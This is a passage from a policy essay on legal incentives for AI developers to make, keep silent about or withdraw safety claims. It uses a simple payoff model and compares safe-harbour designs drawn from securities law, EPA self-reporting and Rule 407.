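| 60, with a 10% chance for the guess too | −1 | −4 | 0 |

If the developer faces no liability, it makes the weak claim. If it faces liability but courts treat guesses leniently, it publishes the guess. It says nothing only in the last row, where courts punish both statements equally. *Omnicare* and California's good-faith exception both make equal punishment less likely.

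Governments can also limit silence by requiring disclosure. In a discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one participant argued that penalties for false statements are worthwhile if developers must also discuss catastrophic risk in enough detail. Another remarked that developers already had reasons to avoid the subject. California requires a summary, but a developer could keep it very general.

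Anthropic said in its amended S-1 that its research threshold had been met, despite the risk of lawsuits. This is some evidence against the argument that such a risk deters disclosure. But Anthropic had to publish a filing to sell its shares, so this is little evidence of what developers would disclose voluntarily.

Withdrawal is harder to encourage than an honest first statement. Suppose a developer has already made the weak claim and would owe 60 if someone sued successfully. If it stays quiet, the chance of that is 10%, so its expected loss is 6. If it publishes a withdrawal notice, plaintiffs get a useful document and the chance might rise to 30%, for an expected loss of 18. Rice and colleagues found that companies that had warned about weak controls were sued more often, which suggests this fear is reasonable. A developer whose original evidence was sound has less to fear, but it may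 not trust a court to recognise that years later.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. A safe harbour for AI developers could reduce the legal risk of withdrawing a safety claim, but a generous one would invite abuse.

In the example above, the developer will withdraw its claim only if the law cuts the damages after a notice from 60 to below 20, so that a 30% chance of paying them costs less than 6. But if the damages fall below 12, the developer does best by making the weak claim at launch, earning 5 in sales, and withdrawing the claim later. Its expected loss would be less than 3.6, leaving it with more than the 1.4 it would get from an honest guess. Only damages between 12 and 20 encourage withdrawal without rewarding the original exaggeration, and no legislature could find such a narrow range in practice.

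A better design would take back what the developer gained. Under a US Environmental Protection Agency policy, companies that discover their own violations can avoid most of the fine if they report them within 21 days and fix them promptly, but the agency can still recover the money they saved by breaking the rules. If the developer in the example had to give up its 5 in sales and owed nothing else, withdrawing would cost less than the 6 it expects to lose by staying quiet, and it would no longer profit from making the weak claim. However, it would be difficult to measure how many sales came from one sentence in a safety report.

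Courts could also limit how plaintiffs use a notice. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, if a company makes something safer after an accident, plaintiffs can't use the change to prove that the company had been negligent. A similar rule for withdrawal notices would stop a developer's notice from becoming the main evidence against it. Plaintiffs could still use the underlying test results and internal messages. A developer might try to put damaging facts in the notice to keep them out of court, so the rule should protect the notice but not the facts in it.

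Protection for companies that add warnings is easier to abuse. Since 1995, US securities law has protected many forecasts if the company gives important reasons they might prove wrong. Companies have responded with long lists of risks. The protection doesn't apply to an initial public offering, so Anthropic couldn't use it for its S-1. A similar rule for safety claims would let a developer keep "very low risk" in the headline and bury the broken test among dozens of warnings.

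California's good-faith exception is weak in a different way, because if every developer relies on the same saturated test, each can argue that doing so was reasonable. The Supreme Court likewise said in *Omnicare* that investors take an industry's customs into account. The audit firms that misclassified SPAC warrants could have made the same argument. Regulators could reduce the problem by announcing when a widely used test no longer works, after which no developer could reasonably rely on it alone.

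Confidential reporting would remove most of a developer's fear of lawsuits, but the developer could then satisfy the regulator without correcting the claim it made to customers. A regulator could keep the details of a dangerous ability secret and still require the developer to publish one sentence withdrawing the claim.

A safe harbour for withdrawals should therefore cover only developers whose records from the time show that they had a reasonable basis for the claim when they first published it. They should also have to publish a withdrawal notice within a few weeks of finding the problem and stop using the claim. A developer that never had good evidence might still prefer to stay silent, so the main pressure on it to withdraw has to come from the risk that employees, evaluators or investigators will find out.
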